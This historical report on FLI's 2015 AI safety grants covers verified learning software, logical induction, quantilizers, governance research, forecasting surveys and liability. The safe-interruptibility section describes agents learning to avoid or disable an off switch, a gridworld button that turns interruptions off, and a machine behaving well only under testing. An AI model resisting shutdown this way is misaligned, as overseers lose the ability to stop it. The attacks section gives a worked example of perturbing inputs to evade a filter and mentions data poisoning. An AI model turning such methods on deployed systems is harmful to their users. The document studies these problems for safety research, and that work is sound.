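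The prover is now based at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Researchers have used it to verify obstacle avoidance in ground robots, the American collision-avoidance system ACAS X and a US government model of train control. Its proofs hold only as far as the equations match reality, so worn brakes could still cause a crash. Neural networks are too large to analyse this way, but engineers can prove that a small set of actions is safe and let the network choose only among those.

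### A learning system with a machine-checked proof

Bugs are unusually hard to find in machine learning software. If a system learns badly, the cause could be noisy data, a poor choice of model or a mistake in the code, and a system with faulty code often still works fairly well. Alex Aiken's project at Stanford proposed to write such software together with a proof that it was correct.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, did this in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They illustrated the method with the function log(1 + eˣ). A learning program needs the function's gradient, which is its rate of change with x. If a programmer mistakenly writes the gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ) instead of eˣ/(1 + eˣ), a test at x = 0 will not find the error, because both formulas give 0.5 there. At x = 2 they give 0.12 and 0.88. When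 the programmer tries to prove the wrong formula correct for every x, the proof gets stuck on a false equation that contains the right formula.

The team used the same approach to build Certigrad, which trains models that include random steps. They proved that the gradients it calculates are correct on average. While writing the proof, they found two bugs in a short piece of code meant to speed up the program, and several conditions missing from their definition of "correct". They trained a small neural network on MNIST with Certigrad and with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The network learned equally well with both, and Certigrad took only 7 per cent longer for each pass through the data.

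Selsam and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the proof. It assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them, and Certigrad relies on an unverified library for its matrix calculations. The proof also covers only the training software, so a correct program can still learn something false from bad data.

Aiken had promised proofs for several methods of reasoning with probabilities, so Certigrad was a change of plan. The change was useful because neural networks became far more important than the methods in the proposal. Selsam and colleagues described their work as the first use of machine-checked proof to develop a learning system.

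It is also an active one. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a system for writing, running and verifying neural networks in the current version of Lean, in a style familiar to users of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. A proof about a neural-network program may not apply if the program people run differs slightly from the one they verified, for instance in how it treats the edges of an image. *TorchLean* addresses this by giving both programs the same precise definition of the network, and Lean checks results from outside tools against that definition.

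Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, wanted guarantees that the probabilities a system calculates are accurate. Exact methods are too slow for large problems, and fast ones usually have no such guarantee. His group worked on estimating the number of possibilities by applying random yes-or-no conditions, each eliminating about half of those remaining. If roughly one possibility is left after ten conditions, there were probably about 1,000 at the start. Conditions that involve many variables give the best guarantees but are slow to check, and one of the group's 2016 papers dealt with making shorter conditions nearly as good.

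### Attacks on learning systems

The round's only security grant went to Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne for his testing software. *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (Kumar, 2016) lists the project as "Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems".

Rubinstein treated an attack as an optimisation problem. Suppose a filter adds up 1,000 measurements, each multiplied by 0.02 or −0.02, and blocks anything that scores above 1. An attacker who can change each measurement by at most 0.1 can lower the score by up to 2 (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02). An input that scored 2.5 would then score 0.5 and get through, although no measurement has changed much.

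In a more complicated model, the attacker cannot tell by inspection which way to change each measurement. Rubinstein's tools would find the direction by automatic differentiation, which calculates how a program's output responds to each input. They would change the measurements slightly in the best direction, undo any change beyond the permitted limit, and repeat. The same approach covers *poisoning*, in which the attacker alters the training data, but the tools would then have to trace the effect of each change through the whole training process.

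Rubinstein had already co-written a 2009 paper, cited by Khani and colleagues, on how attackers could corrupt a spam filter through the messages it learned from. FLI's record of the round lists only one software release, Platzer's, so Rubinstein's tools either came later or were never listed. But the idea was sound, as automatic differentiation is now a basic feature of machine-learning software and researchers routinely use it to build attacks. One failed attack proves little about the next, so other researchers try to prove that no change to the input within a given limit can alter a network's answer. *TorchLean* can check such proofs, and so combines two subjects that FLI had placed under separate headings.

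### Robots that describe their routes

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted people to be able to ask a robot why it had done something and then correct it. Her group already had CoBots, mobile robots that carried out tasks for people. The project would add a way to turn the robots' records of movements and sensor readings into explanations.

Two papers from 2016 dealt with "verbalization", in which a robot describes its journey in ordinary language. Most people would have no use for a full log of positions, but an engineer who wanted to know why the robot was late would need more than "I went to the office". The second paper therefore covered how to refine a description for the listener.

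Explanations of this kind are fairly trustworthy because the robot plans its route explicitly and the software can read the plan. A large neural network keeps no such record and can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so much of the research on explanation now concerns what happens inside the network. DARPA also took up explainable AI soon after Veloso's project began.

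### The 2016 workshop

On 23 June 2016 several of these researchers held a workshop, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. The organisers were Steinhardt, Liang, Dietterich, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. All six came from teams with FLI grants, and FLI lists the event among the workshops it funded.

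Steinhardt (2016) asked in the call for papers (*CfP*) how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would keep doing so on new and possibly hostile inputs. Participants discussed attacks on both training data and finished systems, and how to prove that a system that learns by trial and reward will obey rules about the order of events. They also recommended appointing a "red team" to corrupt data deliberately and see what failed.

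One participant, a grant winner writing for the Future of Life Institute, reported that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions. The writer had every reason to be positive in an account for the funder, but the workshop did continue, with a second edition in December at NIPS, another leading AI conference. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counted 29 papers there and said such events gave safety researchers somewhere to publish. Ziebart's student Anqi Liu gave one of the talks, *Robust Covariate Shift Classification Using Multiple Feature Views*.

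The second edition, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, also moved a little closer to FLI's long-term concerns by adding the question of how to deploy autonomous systems on a scale where people could no longer monitor them. The third edition, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* in 2017, had three themes: robustness to changed or corrupted data, awareness of such changes, and adaptation to them.

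## Theory of advanced agents: the 2015 grants on self-modification, correction and shutdown

Three of the 2015 grants paid for research on machines that might redesign themselves or resist correction, which nobody could yet build. MIRI received $250,000 for "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", a title Soares and Fallenstein had already given to MIRI's research agenda. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge and Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, both studied machines that modify themselves. Kumar wanted them to rely on proofs, but Steunebrink thought proof was the wrong tool. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford worked on shutdown, and the Oxford-Cambridge policy centre reported his paper on it.

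### Trusting a successor

Because of Gödel's theorem, a robot that must prove new software safe before installing it cannot simply assume that whatever the software proves is true. This matters because an inconsistent proof system can prove any action "safe", as Kumar explained in a summary for the Future of Life Institute.

A related result, Löb's theorem, is that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove "if '1 = 2' is provable, then 1 = 2", and so it could prove that 1 = 2. A consistent robot therefore cannot trust all its own proofs in this way, or those of a successor that uses the same system.

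A system can still trust a weaker one. Suppose level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and each higher level adds the assumption that everything the level below proves is true. A robot at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8, but after ten generations no levels are left. Steunebrink complained in the summary that such machines "progressively lose trust in future selves or offspring".

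By 2015 researchers had some partial solutions, but only in theory. Kumar proposed to build toy agents that used them, and hoped to interest the people who write proof software, which had little support for reasoning about itself. That year he and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI published a paper on "proof-producing reflection", which MIRI later sent to Open Philanthropy as one of its five most noteworthy recent results. Much of the work probably predated the grant, since the grants began only in September 2015. In April 2016 Kumar attended a MIRI workshop on self-reference with Daniel Selsam, who later built Certigrad.

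Löb's theorem can also help show that programs will cooperate. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. This is the "if provable, then true" statement that Löb's theorem requires, so the proof exists and both programs cooperate. A 2016 paper by MIRI's Andrew Critch, which FLI lists among the round's results, extended this reasoning to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. The paper directly addressed cooperation between agents, one of the topics in MIRI's grant summary.

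### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result from this period used probabilities in place of proofs. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how confident a reasoner should be about mathematical claims it has not had time to settle. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably assign a probability of about 10 per cent to its being a 7.

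Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because a consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of a statement's consequences as of the statement itself. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from basic arithmetic, so the reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead treated probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes proofs.

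Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked $50. Every purchase after that brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader's gains have no limit. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of A and B is true. A trader who has bought ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10.

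A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit it. These terms have exact meanings:

- An efficient trader is a program that needs at most polynomial time to choose its trades, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The trader's shares count at every value that is still logically possible, given the proofs published so far.

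Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce such a market. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines their orders into those of a single trader. Every day it considers more of the list and looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no money.

Such prices might not exist if traders could switch suddenly from buying to selling. For example, the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at 49 cents and therefore worth $1, so traders should buy, but it is false at 50 cents, so they should sell. The algorithm avoids this by allowing only traders whose orders change smoothly with prices, so there is always a price in between at which they do nothing. If the sentence mentions 80 cents instead, the market's price approaches 80 cents as the days pass.

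Many useful properties follow from the ban on exploitation:

- Each price settles down over time. Theorems approach $1, contradictions approach zero, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.
- The market learns patterns before the prover can confirm them. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market eventually becomes confident of this for each new input, long before anyone could finish running the program.
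- It becomes confident that the axioms of arithmetic will not produce a contradiction within any length of proof that a program can specify. But it never becomes certain that they are consistent in general.
- It trusts its own future prices. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a claim a probability above 95 per cent, it already gives the claim at least 95 per cent on that condition. It makes an exception for paradoxical sentences about its own prices.

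The last of these properties comes closest to solving the successor problem, because a proof system cannot have this kind of general trust in itself. But the property covers only the reasoner's own later beliefs. A robot choosing new software also needs to know whether a differently designed successor will reason well and keep the same goals.

Nobody can use the algorithm in practice, because it has what the team called "abysmal runtime" and cannot prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. Its guarantees also hold only eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes. If a program could give a deadline by which every theorem's price would pass any chosen level below $1, a computer could decide whether any sentence was provable, which logicians have long known to be impossible. The computer would search for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines. If the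 sentence was provable, the search would find a proof. If not, the price would stay below some level under $1 and eventually miss a deadline, which would show that no proof exists.

The team compared logical induction with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out, even in principle. The theory's central idea, consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones, is common in machine learning. Solomonoff's theory is a fair precedent, but it also shows how loosely such a theory can be connected to a working system.

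In its grant summary, MIRI had promised "formal foundations" for agents that are part of the world they reason about. It had not mentioned uncertainty about mathematics, but the promise was broad enough to cover almost anything in MIRI's agenda.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, worked on the problem of a machine whose goal leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gave the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan would cause a crash, a system that always chooses the best-scoring plan will choose it.

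A *quantilizer* starts with ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take, and their usual probabilities. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times its ordinary level.

Suppose ordinary trades earn anything from nothing to $1,000, with every amount equally likely, and one in 100 million causes a crash that costs $1 billion. The ordinary expected harm is then $10 a trade. In the worst case, the trades that cause crashes are also the most profitable:

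| Method | Average profit | Greatest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trading | $500 | $10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | $950 | $100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | $995 | $1,000 |
| Always the most profitable trade | About $1,000 | $1 billion |

Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds only $45 to the average profit but up to $900 to the expected harm. The designers need to know only that ordinary trades are rarely dangerous, not which trades are.

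The guarantee gets much weaker when a machine makes many choices in a row. If it picks from the top tenth separately at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become 10 billion times as likely as before. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but the designers then need a good model of the plans people would make. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a plan that people would almost never think of, so it loses much of the benefit of a very capable machine. Taylor acknowledged this limit in the paper's title, which describes a safer method for "limited optimization".

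Quantilizers do not depend on any particular kind of AI, so they are easier to apply to neural networks than logical induction is. Researchers later adapted them to systems that learn from human demonstrations, by having the system imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations. FLI lists Taylor's paper among the round's results, but she may well have started it before the grants began, because MIRI announced it less than three months later.

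### Testing instead of proof

Besides the loss of trust between generations, Steunebrink's group at IDSIA objected that proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world, and that finding a useful and provably safe change would take either extraordinary foresight or an impossibly long search.

The group proposed "experience-based AI", in which a machine makes many tiny, reversible additions to itself. It tries out each addition without first having to prove anything about it, relies on it more as supporting evidence builds up, and drops it if the evidence goes against it. The researchers would also test whether, under pressure, the machine still kept to the limits they had set. The grant was to produce a general method for controlling this growth.

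This avoids Löb's theorem, because the machine never has to certify its successor in advance. But tests can easily miss rare failures. If a change causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. Reversing the change afterwards is little help if the disaster is irreversible. A capable machine might also behave well only while people are testing it.

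A careful designer would want both proof and testing. A proof covers even the rarest cases, which tests can miss, provided its assumptions hold, and tests can reveal that an assumption is false.

The approach predated the grant. Steunebrink and his colleagues already had a prototype that learned to hold a conversation by observing people, and FLI's list of the round's publications includes a 2013 report on "bounded recursive self-improvement" by a member of the team. The grant's newer results included a 2016 paper on growing self-improving machines and another arguing that AI needed a theory of tasks, so that researchers could choose suitable tests.

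### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong considered a machine that people sometimes have to stop while it learns by trial and reward. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI.

Their example was a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Suppose it earns 0.6 points for a round of sorting and 1 point for a trip outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator switches the robot off and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes from outside. A more capable robot might instead learn to disable the switch.

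Armstrong had earlier suggested paying a machine extra reward to make up for each interruption. The new paper instead treated an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour:

actual behaviour = θI × interruption behaviour + (1 − θI) × normal behaviour

Here I is 1 when the operator presses the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the robot obeys. The interruption behaviour might be to stop or to back away from a cliff.

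A learning method is *safely interruptible* if the robot's normal behaviour eventually becomes as good as the best behaviour for a world without interruptions. This must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the robot does during them, for some schedule in which θ rises to 1. In other words, the robot should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

The definition lets the robot sometimes ignore the button while it is learning, which is a drawback in an emergency stop. If the robot always obeyed, frequent interruptions could stop it from ever finding out what its other actions would do. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one schedule is sufficient in which the chance of ignoring the button can be 1/√n after n visits to a situation, or 10 per cent after 100 visits and 1 per cent after 10,000. Designers can make the robot more obedient from the start, but it will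 then explore more slowly.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, give different results here. Both keep a table with a score, Q, for every action in every situation. After each step they move the score of the latest action towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the new situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the machine actually takes next)

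Here r is the reward the machine has just received, and γ is a discount for later rewards. Suppose the warehouse robot gets no reward for stepping outside, where it can either carry a box, worth 1, or stop, worth 0. Rain forces it to stop half the time. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values stepping outside at 1, the value of the best action available there. Sarsa averages over what the robot actually does next, including the forced stops, and gives 0.5. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the robot goes outside if it uses Q-learning and stays indoors if it uses Sarsa.

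Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under the usual conditions for it to work, and that standard Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the learning target with one that the robot might have chosen.

They also answered a more general worry, that any sufficiently intelligent machine would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its reward. They made small changes to an ideal learner designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter (Hutter won an FLI grant in 2018), which is far too demanding for any real computer to run. They proved that the modified learner was safely interruptible, in a slightly weaker sense, in every deterministic world that a program could simulate. Resistance to shutdown therefore depends on how a machine learns as well as how intelligent it is, though the proof gives no reason to expect that developers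 will choose a safe method.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) welcomed the work as a new approach to corrigibility. FLI counts the work among the round's results, but the work's acknowledgements don't mention FLI. They thank the investor Alexander Tamas and people at the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and DeepMind.

Indifference to interruptions can also cause problems. A robot that knows it will be off from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. every night should put down anything fragile beforehand, but one that acts as if interruptions never happen will not. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. Groups of machines are also harder to interrupt safely, because interrupting them can change what they learn to do together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addressed this problem.

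*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the theory into a practical test, using small simulated worlds to check whether learning systems behave safely. In one, the agent has to cross a square where it has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped. It can take a detour to press a button that turns the interruptions off. Pressing the button earns the most reward, but a safely interruptible agent would not press it.

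According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, policy-gradient methods, like Sarsa, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change sometimes helps. These methods adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of scores. Developers now use methods from this family to train language models, so the favourable result for Q-learning offers little reassurance about those models. A language model can also learn about shutdown from text, and changing how it learns from rewards would not remove that knowledge.

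### The 2016 colloquium

From late May to mid-June 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day colloquium series in Berkeley, with support from MIRI's grant. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, including the grant winners Russell, Selman, Rossi and Dietterich. Four workshops covered transparency, robustness, preference specification, and interactions between multiple agents. These subjects were much closer to mainstream machine learning than most of MIRI's research.

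Steunebrink attended two of the workshops, so the advocates of proof and of testing at least heard each other's arguments. Other participants included Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna. The three wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* with Orseau and others the next year. The colloquium brought MIRI's ideas to people who would soon test similar ones on neural networks, though it may not have led to their collaboration. In August MIRI held a separate workshop on logic and probability for its staff and regular collaborators.

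### The objection from deep learning

Much of this theory described agents that have explicit beliefs and goals and reason by formal logic, but large neural networks are not built that way. Their developers update them without waiting for a proof, so the risk of an update doesn't come from Löb's theorem. Developers also cannot simply replace a network's beliefs with a logical inductor.

Open Philanthropy found it hard to judge MIRI's impact and relied mainly on detailed reviews of individual papers. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, written after MIRI had answered the reviews, traced part of the disagreement to MIRI's pessimism about existing methods. It described AI designs that people could align as a small target in a very large space, one that developers were unlikely to hit without methods with a firmer theoretical basis than the machine learning of the time. If that was right, researchers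 who stayed close to deep learning might be studying the wrong kind of system.

Garrabrant and colleagues argued more mildly that engineers would find it easier to build reliable approximations if they knew the ideal they were approximating. MIRI's grant summary had similarly compared its work to the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before spaceflight. Engineers can apply that equation to a real rocket's mass and exhaust speed, but logical induction has no comparable use in designing a neural network.

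By 2026 the most capable AI systems were large neural networks, and the alternative MIRI had hoped for had not appeared. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It was still pessimistic about deep learning, and it now campaigned for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

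## AI governance and strategy research in the 2015 and 2018 rounds

In 2015, FLI reserved its largest grants for policy research, nine years before MIRI turned to policy. It asked centre grant applicants which AI policies were worth studying, how to judge them, and which would work best.

The Future of Life Institute suggested sorting policies by who would carry them out (the world, a country or an organisation), how strict they were (binding rules or industry guidelines) and what they covered (software, hardware, projects or individuals). This rough scheme gives 24 combinations. A good policy would reduce risk without stifling useful technology. Governments or companies would have to be willing to adopt it, someone would have to check compliance and enforce it, and it would have to be adaptable as circumstances changed.

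These criteria often conflict. A law requiring the owners of large computing centres to register them would be fairly easy to check, because the centres are conspicuous, but a parliament would have to pass it. A company could quickly adopt a guideline against publishing dangerous research, but outsiders could hardly tell whether it was complying.

FLI expected most of the work to go into comparing policies, including "detailed forecasting" of how AI would develop under each one. This was difficult because experts disagreed about how AI would develop even under existing policies.

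### The Oxford-Cambridge centre

The $1.5 million went to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and to CSER at Cambridge. In their project summary, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants promised policies that governments and industry leaders could enact to deal with AI more capable than people. They argued that policy on powerful technologies such as nuclear fission had often come after the technology, and that safety strategies for superhuman AI might take decades to carry out, so work on them had to start early. They also promised to "test" their policies in advance, but did not explain how they would do this for technology that did not yet exist.

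The centre did technical as well as policy research from the start. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) described the grant as funding "policy and technical research", and FHI was recruiting machine learning researchers as well as policy analysts. This explains why Armstrong's paper on safe interruptibility appeared among the results of a policy grant. It also means that the share of the round spent on policy was probably somewhat lower than the apparent 26.8 per cent.

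The centre held two workshops with FLI's money. One, at Oxford, covered technical questions and geopolitics, and participants discussed whether countries might develop AGI together, as they did the International Space Station. The other covered international governance and surveillance. Its participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda and then in global security, and held a session with Open Philanthropy on what large funders could do.

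The centre's best-known policy paper was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). Bostrom thought that sharing AI research would mostly do good in the short term, but that sharing source code and scientific results could later make a race more dangerous. For example, a laboratory with secret methods and a two-year lead could spend a year on safety tests and still be ahead. If openness had cut its lead to two months, it would lose the race by running those tests. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals.

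Musk had co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a laboratory that would share its research widely, so his donation helped pay for a critique of that policy. The paper came fairly close to what FLI had requested, because Bostrom considered the consequences of one policy at different stages of AI development. But his analysis was qualitative and lacked the detailed forecasts FLI had wanted.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds in 2020 and closed it in April 2024. CSER, the Cambridge half of the partnership, survived. It works with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, which studies the long-term effects of AI and helps put policies into practice. The Leverhulme centre opened with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, about ten times FLI's grant, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10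 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). FLI is very unlikely to have brought about the Trust's grant, which came only three months after FLI's projects could begin.

### Forecasts and surveys

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014, so FLI's $49,310 kept an existing project going. Grace also had $8,700 from FHI to cover the months before FLI's money arrived. Her proposal described two studies, one comparing the brain with supercomputers and the other looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology.

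Grace measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, the effectiveness of explosives had doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, or at most once every 550 years. The first nuclear weapons added more than eleven doublings, equivalent to about 6,000 years of progress. Davey (2017) reported in *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* that the project had found no other jump of much more than 100 years. The jump for high-temperature superconductors was close to 100 years, and most of the other technologies showed either no jump or one of 10 to 30 years.

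Grace concluded that people should not expect a big jump by default. The evidence is fairly good, because she looked for jumps and still found few. It is less clear that explosives and superconductors are a good guide to AI, since a software improvement needs no new factory and can spread in a day.

The project became much better known for a survey that its proposal had not mentioned. Grace and four colleagues, including Owain Evans and Allan Dafoe, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060.

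The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers were about 75 years later than those for every task, which makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks. Individual answers also varied widely. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts disagreed and had not thought the question through, but weak evidence about when such machines will arrive.

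The problem persisted in the 2023 edition, which 2,778 researchers answered. They estimated a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The date for tasks was about 13 years earlier than in the previous year's edition, which had put it at about 2060.

The survey reached a large audience for such a small project. Grace's website, *Katja Grace*, describes a paper she co-wrote as one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. FLI's grant probably covered some of the work, since the survey took place during the grant period, which ended in September 2016. FLI later gave the project another $162,000 in general support, according to FLI's *AI Impacts* (2023).

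Bart Selman of Cornell received $24,950 to estimate how quickly AI might go from human-level to superhuman. He planned to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. If a program has to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Such limits might slow an intelligence explosion, but a machine does not need perfect solutions to outperform people. Selman wrote in his summary that there was a "general consensus" that human-level AI was one or two decades away, but Grace's survey found no such consensus.

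### Where to spend effort

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford received $119,670 to work out how funders should divide their money between preparing for AI that might come soon and preparing for AI that might come much later. The main consideration is how many other people will eventually work on each case.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives early, when only 20 people have worked on its safety, and a 90 per cent chance that it arrives after 2,000 have. If the value of one more person's work is inversely proportional to the number who came before, its expected value is 0.1/20, or 0.005, in the early case and 0.9/2,000, or 0.00045, in the late one, so preparing for early arrival is about 11 times as valuable. People also tend to understand nearby problems better than distant ones, which Cotton-Barratt called "near-sightedness", and this is another reason to focus on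 early scenarios. But training new researchers now may help more if AI is far off.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received $100,000 to analyse how superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe. With no past cases to learn from, he and his colleagues used *fault trees*, diagrams that engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a large one. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, their model covered whether people could build a superintelligence, whether they would, and whether they would lose control of it. It also covered whether the designers would make the AI harmful, whether the AI might become harmful by itself, and whether anything, such as another AI system, would deter it.

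To illustrate such a model with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence is possible, a 50 per cent chance that people then build it and a 50 per cent chance that they then lose control of it. Multiplying these gives 20 per cent. If harmful design has a 20 per cent chance and self-taught harmful behaviour an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 44 per cent. If there is a 75 per cent chance that nothing deters the system, multiplying the 20, 44 and 75 per cent gives a total risk of 6.6 per cent.

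Halving the chance of losing control halves the total to 3.3 per cent. Halving the chance of harmful design reduces the total only to about 5.6 per cent, because the system could still become harmful by the other route. These comparisons are more useful than the total, which depends on guesses at every step. Baum admitted that researchers in the field were still unsure what policy they wanted. By September 2016 his team had written about 100 pages of a planned book.

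### When nobody is liable

Peter Asaro of The New School received $116,974 to study who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*). *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) identified two difficulties. Courts usually hold manufacturers responsible for harms they could have foreseen, but a system that keeps learning after its sale may do things nobody could have foreseen. Such a system can also act without a human user whom a court could blame, and it is not a legal person itself.

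Employment law illustrates the gap in liability. If a driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, the employer usually pays, but if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend, the driver pays. An AI system that acts outside its assigned task has no money and cannot be sued in its own name.

Asaro considered several existing remedies:

- *Joint and several liability* lets a victim collect everything from whichever responsible party can pay. If a hobbyist with $10,000 is 90 per cent to blame for $1 million of damage, the manufacturer could have to pay the other $990,000. Asaro expected manufacturers to respond by stopping customers from modifying their products.
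- *Strict liability* makes a designated party pay even if it was not careless, as the keeper of a tiger must. Asaro feared that this would slow useful inventions and leave only large companies in the market.
- *Insurance* spreads the cost, but insurers have to estimate the risk first, and some catastrophes may be too big to insure.

Asaro wanted a new account of agency and responsibility but left it for later work. His case against strict liability is weaker than it looks, because there is a good argument for keeping a product off the market if the company would lose money on it after paying for the harm it causes. That argument fails when the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, because the company would never pay the full cost.

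### Human control of weapons

The Future of Life Institute (2016) reported that Asaro also wanted governments to forbid machines from deciding to use lethal force. Heather Roff of Arizona State University and Oxford received $136,918 to clarify what human control of weapons should mean.

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations usually mentioned only two or three existing examples. Roff used public information to compile a database of 284 systems from Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She recorded which of about 20 capabilities each system had, then combined these into scores for moving by itself, finding targets and setting its own goals. In *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, Kumar (2016) reported that most "smart" weapons scored highly on the first two, but few if any could set goals.

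This was useful because it showed diplomats that much of the technology already existed. But the method is limited because armies keep many capabilities secret, and a yes-or-no entry for target identification does little to distinguish a crude heat-seeking missile from a system that can tell types of vehicle apart.

Roff thought that demanding a human "in the loop" was unhelpful, since people will always decide at some point to use a weapon. She saw a harder question in how much they must know and control when it attacks. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 proposed that the technology should be predictable and transparent, that its users should have accurate information, and that someone should be able to intervene in time. They wrote the paper for that year's UN meeting, so it reached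 its intended readers more directly than most of the round's research.

### Markets, taxes and codes of conduct

Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 for his simulations of trading algorithms. Before testing new market rules, his team planned to find the strategies that no trader would want to abandon. This step is important because a rule that prevents a crash among today's algorithms might be useless once their owners change them.

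Wellman also planned to model how a mistaken price could spread through the debts that banks and funds owe one another. He and a colleague had given a talk on AI threats to the financial system in June 2015, a month before FLI announced the awards, so the grant probably expanded a project he was already pursuing. A trading program that learned to manipulate markets by itself would also illustrate Asaro's problem, because prosecutors often have to prove intent.

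Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318 to study taxation during a transition to full automation. He worried that unemployment would require higher taxes when technological progress depended on the effort of those still working. Suppose all workers earn the same and each unemployed person receives 30 per cent of a worker's pay. Workers then need to pay about 3 per cent in tax if 90 per cent of people have jobs, 30 per cent if half do, and 90 per cent if a quarter do.

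The problem is less severe if governments can tax the owners of the machines, but the tax might discourage investment. FLI's selection of publications from the round includes none by Webb. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received a further $69,000 for the Washington meeting on AI and jobs. He planned to invite policymakers and the heads of funding agencies.

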